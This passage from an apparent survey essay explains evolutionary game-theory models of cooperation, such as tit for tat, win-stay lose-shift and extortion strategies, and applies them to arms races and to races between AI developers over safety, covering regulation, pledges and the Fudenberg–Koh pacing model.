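Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every strategy without random moves has a weakness of this kind if players give future payoffs enough weight. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives the condition as a discount factor δ greater than the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). With the running payoffs, this threshold is 1/3.

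For any strategy s, one can construct a twin that behaves identically whenever it meets s or itself, and differs only in situations that these matches never produce. The twin earns the same as s, so s cannot drive it out. One can then add a third strategy that does produce such a situation and treats the twin better than it treats s. Even a tiny number of players using this third strategy is enough for the twin to earn more than s and spread.

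Brembs's example uses tit for tat and tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Neither defects first, so they always cooperate with each other. A third strategy, suspicious tit for tat, defects in the first round and then copies the other side. At δ = 0.9, tit for tat earns about 24 against it because the two take turns defecting, while tit for two tats earns 27 because it doesn't retaliate for the first defection. If occasional experiments keep a few suspicious players in the population, tit for two tats gradually replaces tit for tat. The suspicious players then do well, because they earn 32 against tit for two tats, more than cooperators earn against one another.

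Brembs adds that Lorberbaum extended the proof in 1994 to strategies with random moves. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discuss the still stronger result that, with enough rounds, every Nash equilibrium of the game is open to what they call indirect invasion. This happens when a harmless new strategy drifts in and allows another strategy to spread that could not have spread alone.

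Mutual defection can also be displaced. Suspicious tit for tat defects first and then copies the other side, so among defectors it behaves exactly like constant defection. Suppose some of the population has drifted to it, and a newcomer arrives who cooperates twice before copying the other side. At δ = 0.9 the newcomer earns 8.1 against a constant defector and 27 against a suspicious player, while everyone else earns 10. The newcomer's strategy can therefore spread once suspicious players make up about a tenth of the population, which means an arms race can end this way without anyone planning it.

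García and van Veelen tested the theory with simulations that placed no limit on the complexity of strategies. In each generation, players met in random pairs, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a 75% chance of another round after each one. Players who scored more left more successors, and each successor's strategy had a one in 10,000 chance of changing at random. Populations moved repeatedly between defection and cooperation. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures from an equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

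They conclude that cleverer players would not escape the cycles, because the theory covers every possible deterministic strategy, including those too complex for any computer to carry out. The instability theorem alone doesn't determine the average level of cooperation, which can still vary a great deal. They argue that this level depends mainly on which new strategies players tend to try.

### What mistakes change

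Twins do equally well only because the situations in which they differ never arise. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation arises occasionally and the twins earn different scores. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd used this to answer the earlier result, showing that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Ordinary tit for tat fails this condition, just as it fails subgame perfection, but a modified version meets it.

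*The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) analyses contrite tit for tat, a version of tit for tat that tracks each player's standing. A player who defects without justification loses good standing and regains it by cooperating while the other side retaliates. The retaliating player keeps its good standing.

This rule puts unconditional cooperators at a slight disadvantage. When a contrite player defects by mistake, its partner is allowed to defect once in return and earn 5, whereas an unconditional cooperator earns only 3 in that round. If mistakes occur in 1% of rounds and δ is 0.9, the cooperator loses about 0.2 points out of 30, which is enough to stop free drift in a large population.

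Constant defection also meets Boyd's condition, so his result helps cooperation less than it may seem to. Mistakes can make either a treaty or an arms race stable. In 1990, Fudenberg and Maskin found that evolutionary stability favours cooperation when observations are noisy and strategies have limited complexity. The answer therefore depends on how one models the noise and the available strategies.

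The kind of mistake also matters. Contrite tit for tat copes well when a player accidentally makes the wrong move, but Boerlijst and colleagues note that it is vulnerable when a player misperceives the other's move. The two sides then disagree about who is in good standing, and each thinks its own retaliation is justified. Governments that rely on uncertain intelligence about each other's weapons are at least as likely to misperceive a move as to make a wrong one by accident.

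### Two more forgiving rivals of tit for tat

Tit for tat does badly against itself when either player can make mistakes. In a very long game, any constant error rate below one half lowers the average payoff from 3 per round to 2.25, the same as if both players chose at random. Generous tit for tat fixes this by sometimes cooperating after the other side defects. The recommended probability of doing so is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which is one third with the payoffs used here. A higher probability would let less cooperative strategies exploit it.

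Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which players respond, with some randomness, to the other side's last move. Defectors took over at first. If a few players close to tit for tat were present, those players recovered once the defectors had run out of victims. Tit for tat was essential for starting cooperation, but generous tit for tat then replaced it.

When Nowak and Sigmund (1993) let players take their own last move into account too, a different strategy usually won, as they report in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*. Under win-stay lose-shift, a player repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3 and changes it after getting 1 or 0. Two such players recover quickly from a mistake. If A defects by accident, both defect in the next round, get 1 each, and return to cooperation. A player using this rule also exploits unconditional cooperators, because an accidental defection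 against one pays 5 and so the player keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't gradually spread through the population and make it easier for defectors to invade.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 90% of these simulations reached steady cooperation after ten million generations, and strategies close to win-stay lose-shift dominated about 92% of the cooperative populations. When the economist Bruce Linster simulated similar strategies without random moves, grim trigger generally made up more than half of the population instead. It probably did so well because players never made mistakes, which are disastrous when two grim-trigger players meet.

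Win-stay lose-shift is also vulnerable to constant defection in the running example. It cooperates with a constant defector every other round, so the defector's payoff alternates between 5 and 1. At δ = 0.9 this is worth about 31, slightly more than the 30 from cooperating. Each defection is followed by only one round of punishment, which is too short with these payoffs. Players can fix this by returning to cooperation after mutual defection with a probability of no more than 89%. If the temptation T were 4 instead of 5, the original rule would work for any δ of at least 1/2.

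*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that a cooperative strategy's stability also depends on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. When they move simultaneously, win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if mistakes are rare and cooperation is valuable enough. When they take turns and remember only the last round, no fully cooperative strategy is evolutionarily stable if mistakes are possible. Rival governments often take turns, as when one announces a deployment and the other then decides how to respond.

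### What extortion can and cannot achieve

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player in a long repeated game can fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) say these "zero-determinant" strategies give a player unusual control over both sides' long-term payoffs. An extortionist uses this control to get a larger share of the gains from cooperation.

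Suppose A wants its gain over mutual defection to be twice B's. With the running payoffs, A can enforce this by cooperating with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that A cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only A cooperated | 10% |
| Only A defected | 60% |
| Both defected | 0% |

B's best response is to cooperate every time. B then averages 2.25 per round, 1.25 more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1, while A averages 3.5, a gain of 2.5. If B always defects, both eventually get 1. Whenever B raises its own score, A's score rises by twice as much.

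Extortionists do badly against each other. Each is set to take twice the other's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so they settle into mutual defection. They also end up with 1 per round against tit for tat, which keeps long-run scores equal. In a population of unconditional cooperators, they outscore the cooperators only while they make up less than two sevenths of the population, because beyond that they meet one another too often.

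García and van Veelen report that extortion can help cooperation get started in an evolving population but never lasts. Stewart and Plotkin found better prospects for generous zero-determinant strategies, under which a player accepts more than half of any shortfall from full cooperation. However, whether extortion lasts depends on how players revise their strategies. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, simulated players who interact only with their neighbours. Extortion did not survive when players copied more successful neighbours, but it could survive alongside other strategies when players considered what would score best against their current neighbours.

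Two states resemble the second case more closely. An extortionate state need not play against copies of itself, which is what holds extortion back in a population. But its rival can refuse to give in. In the example, B loses 1.25 points per round by refusing, half of the 2.5 that A loses. Extortion between states is therefore a bargaining contest, and A succeeds only if B adapts first.

### Small numbers and luck

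The theory so far mostly assumes a population so large that chance hardly matters. In a small population, luck can let a bad strategy take over or a good one die out. Biologists measure this with the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy eventually takes over the whole population.

In a standard model, one player at a time passes on its strategy to a randomly chosen member of the population, and players with higher scores are more likely to do so. With n players, a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage has a fixation probability of 1/n. In general it is

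1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + ... + r₁r₂···rₙ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the natives' average score divided by the newcomers' when there are i newcomers. The next table applies the formula to tit for tat and constant defection, using the ten-round scores and pairing each player with all the others.

| Players | Luck alone | One tit-for-tat player replaces defectors | One defector replaces tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|---|
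| 2 | 50% | 39% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 29% |
| 5 | 20% | 23% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | Practically 0% |

Tit for tat has a clear advantage among a hundred players and a modest one among five, because tit-for-tat players earn 30 from one another. With only two players, the defector has the advantage, earning 14 to the tit-for-tat player's 9.

These figures assume that scores fully determine whose strategy spreads. If other influences matter more, selection is weaker and all the probabilities move closer to what luck alone would give. For weak selection in a large population, Nowak and colleagues derived the one-third rule in 2004. It applies when each of two strategies is the best reply to itself. A newcomer's strategy then has a better chance of taking over than luck alone would give if it would outscore the natives' strategy when used by a third of the population. Tit for tat passes this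 test against defectors, since it would score 16 to their 11.3. Defectors who made up a third of a tit-for-tat population would score 12.7 to the natives' 23, so selection works against them.

The mutation rate, which is how often players try new strategies, determines how often these contests occur. When mutation is rare, a new strategy usually wins or dies out before the next appears, but frequent mutation keeps many strategies in the population at once, which makes a calculation with only two of them unreliable.

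### What is a population of states?

Neither two nuclear powers nor five AI laboratories reproduce, so the evolutionary test applies to them only if something else varies, succeeds or fails, and spreads.

One possibility is that states or firms copy the policies of others that have done well. This is the usual interpretation in models of AI development that assume a large population of developers. To copy in this way, they must be able to see the results and know which policy produced them. AI companies can see one another's products and hire one another's staff, so copying is plausible in AI development. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because a government cannot learn from the success or failure of a programme it doesn't know exists.

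Copying also hurts both players when there are only two. If each adopts the policy of whichever has done better, the tit-for-tat state will copy the cheat that beat it by 14 to 9, and both will then get 1 per round. The evolutionary test then favours whoever is ahead, even if both would have done far better by cooperating. Two states that judge themselves only against each other are in roughly this position.

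The population could also consist of policies competing inside each government. Parties and ministries propose alternatives, and a policy spreads when officials keep it after it has worked. This can happen with just two states, but it is slow. If each generation is a four-year term of office, tit for tat would take 64 years to rise from 10% to 90% in the example above.

Learning within a single pair can also produce quite different results from selection in a population. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated two players who repeatedly considered small changes to their own strategies and adopted those that would raise their own payoffs. Only about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. Pairs that began by defecting kept defecting, because neither player could raise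 its own payoff by making a small change alone.

The result changed when only one of the two learners was selfish. The other tried to raise the joint payoff when their scores were close and to reduce the gap when they weren't, and most pairs then reached cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues also let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning did well if players changed their learning rules about as often as their strategies, but became unstable if they changed the rules more slowly. A government that adjusts its policy every year and reconsiders its basic aims once in a generation is closer to the slower case.

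Larger groups raise the problem of changing partners. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) study an infinite population of strangers who meet once and see a few of each other's past actions. A small share of players follow fixed habits whatever the payoffs. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, the only equilibrium that survives in their main model is constant defection. The payoffs in the running example meet this condition, since defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Cooperation becomes possible if players see only how a partner treated cooperators, because retaliation against defectors then doesn't appear on a player's record. This gives AI companies that deal with many partners a reason to keep a shared record of who broke a commitment first. Such a record matters less to two states that can retaliate directly.

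The best defence of evolutionary reasoning about politics is that it requires little of the players. They don't need to calculate equilibria or trust one another, as long as they tend to drop policies that do badly. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, show that, under the standard dynamics, retaliatory strategies that never defect first need the smallest share of the population to sustain themselves, and constant defection needs the largest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this smallest share approaches one half as players become more patient, so these cooperators can resist any single invasion by a smaller group. The result holds for both stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas, and it gives a reason to expect retaliatory cooperation to be hard to dislodge, although a series of small invasions might still do so.

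The best objection is that selection requires many failures that the players survive. A firm that loses a product race can try again, but a state that loses a nuclear war may not be able to, and nobody can run enough separate arms races for the bad policies to die out. Governments also reason ahead, so they may avoid a disastrous policy that no rival has tried, or abandon a good one because of a mistaken fear. Even in biology, where players actually reproduce, *Game theory in biology* questions whether repeated prisoner's dilemmas match how real organisms typically interact.

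The objection seems to rule out using invasion thresholds or fixation probabilities to forecast what two or five rivals will do. It is weaker against the account of how cooperation decays, because that account doesn't require a large population. A single government can stop paying for monitoring and lose the means to retaliate while its rival is still complying. The rival's behaviour won't reveal the change until the rival, or a new government there, tests whether the first government can still retaliate.

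## What do evolutionary models of AI races predict?

Most evolutionary models of AI development build on a single race model, in which developers can finish sooner by neglecting safety. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built it in *To regulate or not* to find out when such a race needs regulation. They relied on theory because there was too little data to study AI races directly. The model's predictions depend mainly on how long the race lasts and how likely unsafe work is to backfire.

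### The race and its payoffs

Two developers each need W rounds of safe work to reach a breakthrough. Safe work costs c per round and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids that cost and proceeds at speed s > 1, so a developer that is always unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. Sales of early products bring in b per round, which the developers split in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers who finish together share it.

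In each round, the public has a chance q of finding out that a developer is working unsafely, and that developer then sells nothing that round. A developer that has been unsafe throughout also has a chance p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings, including the prize. The table gives one round's payoff to the developer on the left, before any setback.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
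|---|---|---|
| **Work safely** | π₁₁ = b/2 − c | π₁₂ = (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c |
| **Work unsafely** | π₂₁ = (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | π₂₂ = (1 − q²)b/2 |

Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Without monitoring (q = 0), two safe developers get 1 each per round, and two unsafe developers get 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6. Both developers do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and only the risk of a setback can make safety worthwhile.

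Developers choose among three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means playing tit for tat. The next table gives average payoffs per round over the whole race. It leaves out the small effect of the first round on matches between conditionally safe and always unsafe developers.

| | against always safe | against always unsafe | against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
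| **Always safe** | B/2W + π₁₁ | π₁₂ | B/2W + π₁₁ |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p)(sB/W + π₂₁) | (1 − p)(sB/2W + π₂₂) | (1 − p)(sB/W + π₂₂) |
| **Conditionally safe** | B/2W + π₁₁ | π₂₂ | B/2W + π₁₁ |

A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one falls behind in the first round. It works just as fast as the unsafe one from the second round on but never catches up, so it gets no share of the prize.

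### Why the length of the race matters

The table compares a race of 100 rounds with a race of a million rounds. In both, the prize is 10,000, the risk of a setback is 60% and nobody monitors safety.

| | against always safe | against always unsafe | against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short race: always safe** | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| **Short race: always unsafe** | 61 | 31 | 61 |
| **Short race: conditionally safe** | 51 | 2 | 51 |
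| **Long race: always safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Long race: always unsafe** | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| **Long race: conditionally safe** | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per round and sales only 4. A developer facing a conditionally safe rival gets 61 by being unsafe and 51 by being safe, so conditional safety is not a Nash equilibrium. Reciprocity hardly matters because retaliation comes too late to affect the prize and changes only the sales.

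In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing to the average payoff, so retaliation again deters unsafe development. An unsafe developer gets 0.81 against a conditionally safe one, less than the 1.0 it would get by being safe. Conditional safety can therefore sustain itself even if nobody monitors the developers.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who met in pairs and tended to copy those with higher payoffs, with new strategies appearing only rarely. Unsafe developers dominated short races unless the risk of a setback was about 80% or more, while safe and conditionally safe developers dominated long ones. Against unsafe developers, conditional safety did better than unconditional safety when monitoring was weak. It did worse when monitoring was strong, because a developer that is always safe takes the whole market whenever the public catches its unsafe rival.

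With the numbers in the table, once the race lasts about 2,900 rounds, a population of unsafe developers is more likely to turn conditionally safe than a conditionally safe population is to turn unsafe. This figure depends on the questionable assumption that a conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe one has no risk of a setback, even though it works unsafely in every round after the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the race would have to last about 20,000 rounds.

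### When developers' choices leave them all worse off

In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers get about B/2W each and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)sB/2W, so both do better with safety if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a separate question. It has the advantage if safe developers would earn more than unsafe ones in a population split evenly between them, which requires

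p > 1 − 1/(3s).

These conditions divide short races into three zones. The limits below are for s = 1.5.

| Risk of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What spreads | Han and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Innovation zone |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work | Dilemma zone |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Compliance zone |

Han and colleagues conclude that short races need regulation only in the dilemma zone. This zone grows with the number of developers, because a single unsafe developer can take the whole prize from all the others. With five developers, the same comparison puts the zone's upper limit at about 94%, up from 78%.

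The lower limit is less convincing. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but may lose it, so almost their only gain is finishing in two thirds of the time. This gain is large in the model because payoffs are averaged per round, as if the developers could go straight on to another race. If there is only one race and total payoffs matter, the same numbers give a dilemma zone from less than 1% to about 66%. The single-race version seems closer to a race for a decisive breakthrough in AI.

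In long races the dilemma can be reversed, with developers choosing safety even though unsafe work would give them higher payoffs. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in these cases. Without monitoring, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if the risk of a setback is below 50%, but conditional safety prevails at any risk above 25%. The gap between 25% and 50% also arises because conditionally safe developers don't suffer the setback, and it closes if they do. Strict monitoring can create a similar gap. If the public catches unsafe work in half of all rounds, safety prevails at any level of risk, although both developers would have higher payoffs from unsafe work at risks below a third.

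In an article for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that one rule for all AI races would work badly, and that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. Their conclusion about short races is better supported than the advice to encourage risk in long races, which is based only on the developers' own gains and losses.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

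A regulator would find it hard to tell which zone a race is in, since nobody knows the risks of a new technology in advance. Researchers have used later versions of the model to look for measures that would help in the dilemma zone without doing harm in the other zones.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can give up some of their own payoff to slow down unsafe rivals or speed up other safe developers. They might slow a rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe developer by sharing knowledge and staff. Punishing unsafe rivals can reduce unsafe work, but it can also suppress that work in the innovation zone, where unsafe work benefits the developers. Rewarding safe developers avoids this problem and in several scenarios speeds up development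 while keeping it safe.

Punishment works best when it slows the punisher only a little. Suppose a safe developer works at speed 1 and an unsafe one at speed 1.5, and a sanction slows the unsafe developer by 1, to 0.5. If imposing the sanction slows the safe developer by 0.3, it continues at 0.7 and is now the faster of the two, but if imposing it slows the safe developer by 1, it stops.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which developers can pledge beforehand to be safe. The pledge binds only if both sides make it, and only a developer who breaks it is punished, either by the rival or by an institution. A developer can keep the pledge, break it, or decline it and work safely or unsafely without penalty. The most important strategy is to pledge, punish rivals who cheat, and work unsafely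 against those who refuse to pledge.

When rivals imposed the sanctions, developers who openly refused to pledge dominated if the risk of a setback was low. Those who pledged and punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and those who developed safely without pledging dominated at higher risks. In all three zones, the outcome was therefore the one with the highest payoff for developers, and nobody had to estimate the risk first. Sanctions by an institution gave similar results. Some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient.

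Pledges succeed in a short race where conditional safety fails, because developers learn a rival's intentions earlier. A conditionally safe developer discovers that its rival is unsafe only after falling behind. A developer whose rival refuses to pledge can work unsafely from the first round, so the rival gains no head start. The model assumes that developers can detect a broken pledge and slow down whoever broke it before the race is over, but an AI company that trains a model in secret might finish first.

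### Regulators, users and journalists

Regulators also have their own interests. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models separate populations of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for effective enforcement. Regulators receive funding when users adopt the system.

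Let k be the cost of enforcement and v the extra cost of punishing an unsafe developer. If a share x of users adopt and a share y of developers are safe, a regulator's gain from enforcing the rules is

−k − x(1 − y)v.

This gain is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing however severe the penalties for developers. Paying regulators a reward, f, for each unsafe developer they catch changes the gain to −k + x(1 − y)(f − v). Regulators can then gain from enforcing, but only while there are unsafe developers to catch. Once all developers are safe, regulators save money by stopping, so unsafe development returns and the cycle repeats.

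Alalawi and colleagues get a lasting solution when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding, so its gain from enforcement becomes

−k + gx + (f − v)x(1 − y).

When all users adopt and all developers are safe, good regulation can last if the funding (g) exceeds the cost of enforcement (k) and the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. In the examples with funding of 4, good regulation lasts when enforcement costs 0.5 but not when it costs 5.

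Users need a way to learn which regulators do their job. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators, who can pay to investigate either developers or regulators. A commentator gains reputation from a correct recommendation and loses it from a wrong one. Without investigating, it is wrong with probability w. Investigation is worthwhile if

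yw(reputation gained + reputation lost) > cost of investigating,

where y is now the share of users who follow recommendations. If all users do, w is one half, and the gain and loss are 1 each, an investigation is worth paying for at a cost of 0.5. At a cost of 5, the gain in reputation would have to exceed 9.

When commentators investigated developers, their reports could replace official regulation because nobody bought unsafe products. Regulators then had little reason to do their own work. Official regulation was still necessary when commentators investigated regulators instead.

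Both models apply best to products that the public can refuse to buy. Consumers have much less influence over a government laboratory or a company that mainly wants to reach a breakthrough first. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies.

### Agreements that need enough participants

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) ask when researchers will follow voluntary ethics guidelines, without modelling a race. They cite a survey that found at least 84 documents setting out principles for AI, few of which had any means of enforcement.

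Their model divides a population of 100 into groups, such as laboratories or university departments. Each member starts with the same endowment and can give up a fraction c of it to follow the guidelines. If enough members of a group do so, everyone in it keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a chance r that all of them lose a fraction m. The harm is collective, unlike the personal setback in the race model. In any group, those who ignore the guidelines end up with more than those who follow them, because they don't give up c. Strategies spread by imitation, with some random errors.

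Cooperation was more likely to succeed when it cost less, when people thought failure was more dangerous, when fewer cooperators were needed, and when groups were small. One member's cooperation changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short. If half of a group must cooperate and only a tenth of the population does, one person's choice decides the outcome about 24% of the time in a group of four, but only about 0.003% of the time in a group of twenty. If failure costs half of the endowment on average, a member of the group of four gains by cooperating as long as it costs less than about 12% of the endowment. In the group of twenty, almost any cost is too high.

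LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend voluntary agreements among small groups, starting with a few modest commitments. Small groups make sense for harms that stay within a group, such as a laboratory's loss of reputation. They are much less helpful against an AI disaster that would affect everyone, because dividing developers into small groups doesn't reduce the number who must show restraint. LaCroix and Mohseni present their results as tentative hypotheses to combine with evidence and experiments.

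### Is selection a substitute for strategy?

Developers in these models copy what has worked for others, whereas real companies and governments plan ahead. In the short race, this difference doesn't change the result for most of the dilemma zone. With the numbers used above, if the risk of a setback is below about 66%, unsafe work is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does, so developers who plan ahead would reach the same result as those who imitate.

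Above a risk of 66%, the race becomes a stag hunt. Imitation favours unsafe work up to a risk of 78% and safe work beyond it. Developers who deliberate could settle on either. Two who convinced each other that they would work safely could both do so at a risk of 70%, while two who distrusted each other could still race at 90%. The prediction that safety will prevail at high risk is therefore less reliable than the prediction that developers will cut corners at moderate risk.

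The prediction that developers will become safer also assumes that unsafe developers bear the losses from their own mistakes. They lose their earnings, others see this and stop copying them, and the population gradually becomes safer. An AI disaster that harmed everyone, like a nuclear war, might leave nobody to learn from it. In their work on incentives, Han and colleagues defend their focus on personal risk by arguing that AI's risks fall more on individual developers and users than climate change's risks do. That may be true of a faulty product, but not of the disasters that most worry advocates of a slowdown.

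Their stronger reply is that the results for short races stay the same if the developers share the damage from a setback. This is correct, but it covers only the participants. The loser of a short race gets almost nothing anyway, so it has little to lose in a disaster. People outside the race have far more to lose. Suppose each setback also does them harm equal to ten times a safe developer's share of the prize. Safe work is then better for everyone together at any risk above about 3%, instead of 33%. Developers' incentives don't change, so unsafe work still spreads at any risk up to 78%. Counting this harm makes the case for regulation considerably stronger than the original zones imply.

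The modellers also defend imitation as a description of behaviour. Alalawi and colleagues make the common argument that imitation requires little of the players. Balabanova and colleagues add that models with random errors in imitation have helped explain how people behave in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a fitted model of this kind also matched the direction of one effect among human players. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between short experiments and long-run evolution among the field's open questions.

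Another limitation is that the model treats the length of the race as fixed and known. Han and colleagues point out that discovering unsafe work might delay a breakthrough, and that general AI may require the results of several races. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, also warns that believing there is a race can create one. Under the model's payoffs, developers who wrongly think a decisive prize is 100 rounds away have the same reason to cut corners as developers who are right.

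## Would self-interested AI developers slow down without a regulator?

Developers that plan ahead will consider how their rivals would respond to a slowdown. The repeated prisoner's dilemma represents such responses well, but it assumes that the payoffs are the same in every round. An AI company that races for a year keeps its better models afterward, even if its rivals retaliate.

In the running example, cooperation under grim trigger needs a discount factor δ of at least 1/2. If a defector's lead lasts, so that it gets 2 per round instead of 1 once both sides are racing, the threshold rises to 2/3. If the defector gets 3 per round, it loses nothing in later rounds by defecting, so no amount of patience will keep it to the agreement.

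A better model has to include how capabilities accumulate over time. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would limit development to the pace of safety work.

### A race against safety research

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the sum of its past development, so it never falls. The safety threshold, X, is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1.

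The risk of disaster depends on D, the distance between the more capable firm and the safety threshold. There is no risk while D is zero or less. Above the threshold the firms face a hazard, λ(D), which is the chance of disaster per unit of time and never falls as D grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0,

so its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Firms discount future profit at a rate r, and each sees immediately what the other does.

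Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait for it. Once the firms are level with each other at the safety threshold, both advance at speed g and face no risk. If they are level but somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are very far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting.

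Since a race becomes more dangerous as it goes on, Fudenberg and Koh summarise its risk by the effective hazard, λₑ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth the same to a firm. As multiples of a firm's current profit rate, the two ways of playing are worth:

- Pacing forever: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- Racing forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λₑ)

The example sets α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and the hazard rises in proportion to D, steeply enough to make λₑ = 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.345. The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is 20 years, a racing firm raises its own profit by about 10% a year and lowers its rival's by about 5%. Both firms discount the future by about 15% a year, and each year of racing adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. Such a race has a one in three chance of ending in disaster within ten years and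 an 80% chance within twenty.

### Three levels of risk

Which equilibria exist depends on whether the effective hazard is below, between or above two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1 in the example. The third column of the table shows the risk each range implies on the 20-year scale if only the steepness of the hazard's rise changes.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Chance of disaster in 20 years of racing | Markov perfect equilibria |
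|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Below 52% | Racing, but no permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | 52% to 84% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Above 84% | Pacing, but not universal racing |

The lower cutoff is the net growth each firm loses when both slow down. Each gives up (1 − g)α from its own progress and gains (1 − g)β because its rival slows too. If the hazard they avoid is smaller than this net loss, both are better off racing. Either firm can secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so neither would accept permanent pacing.

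The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the full amount a leader gives up if it slows down while its rival races. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than that. Between the cutoffs, the leader's best choice depends on what the rival will do. This middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because the firms take profit from each other.

Suppose one firm is on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it races, it earns 0.3448 times its current profit rate. If it slows to the speed of safety until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, it earns 0.3396, because it gave up its lead for only a short period without risk. Racing is therefore the better reply to a rival that always races. But if the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader earns about 0.370. The middle range is thus a kind of stag hunt, and cooperation is fairly easy in this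 example because the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will do the same.

Between the cutoffs, a regulator may only have to convince each firm that the other will slow down, since pacing then sustains itself. Below the lower cutoff, it would have to hold both firms back for as long as the danger lasts, because both would rather race. Some races in that range are extremely dangerous. In the example, the firms prefer racing even at a 50% chance of disaster within 20 years, because they discount the future heavily and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be easier to restrain if they took some account of the losses to society.

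The result for high risk rules out the equilibrium in which both firms race in every situation, but not every equilibrium that includes some racing. Even if both firms pace whenever they can, a leader that starts far enough above the safety threshold will race forever.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety research favours pacing, because it reduces the sacrifice even more than it reduces the danger of a race. If safety in the example advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the effective hazard would fall from 0.9 to about 0.26, but the upper cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.2, so universal racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But if the hazard rose about 40% less steeply with D, universal racing would remain an equilibrium however close safety research came to full speed.

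### What threats add

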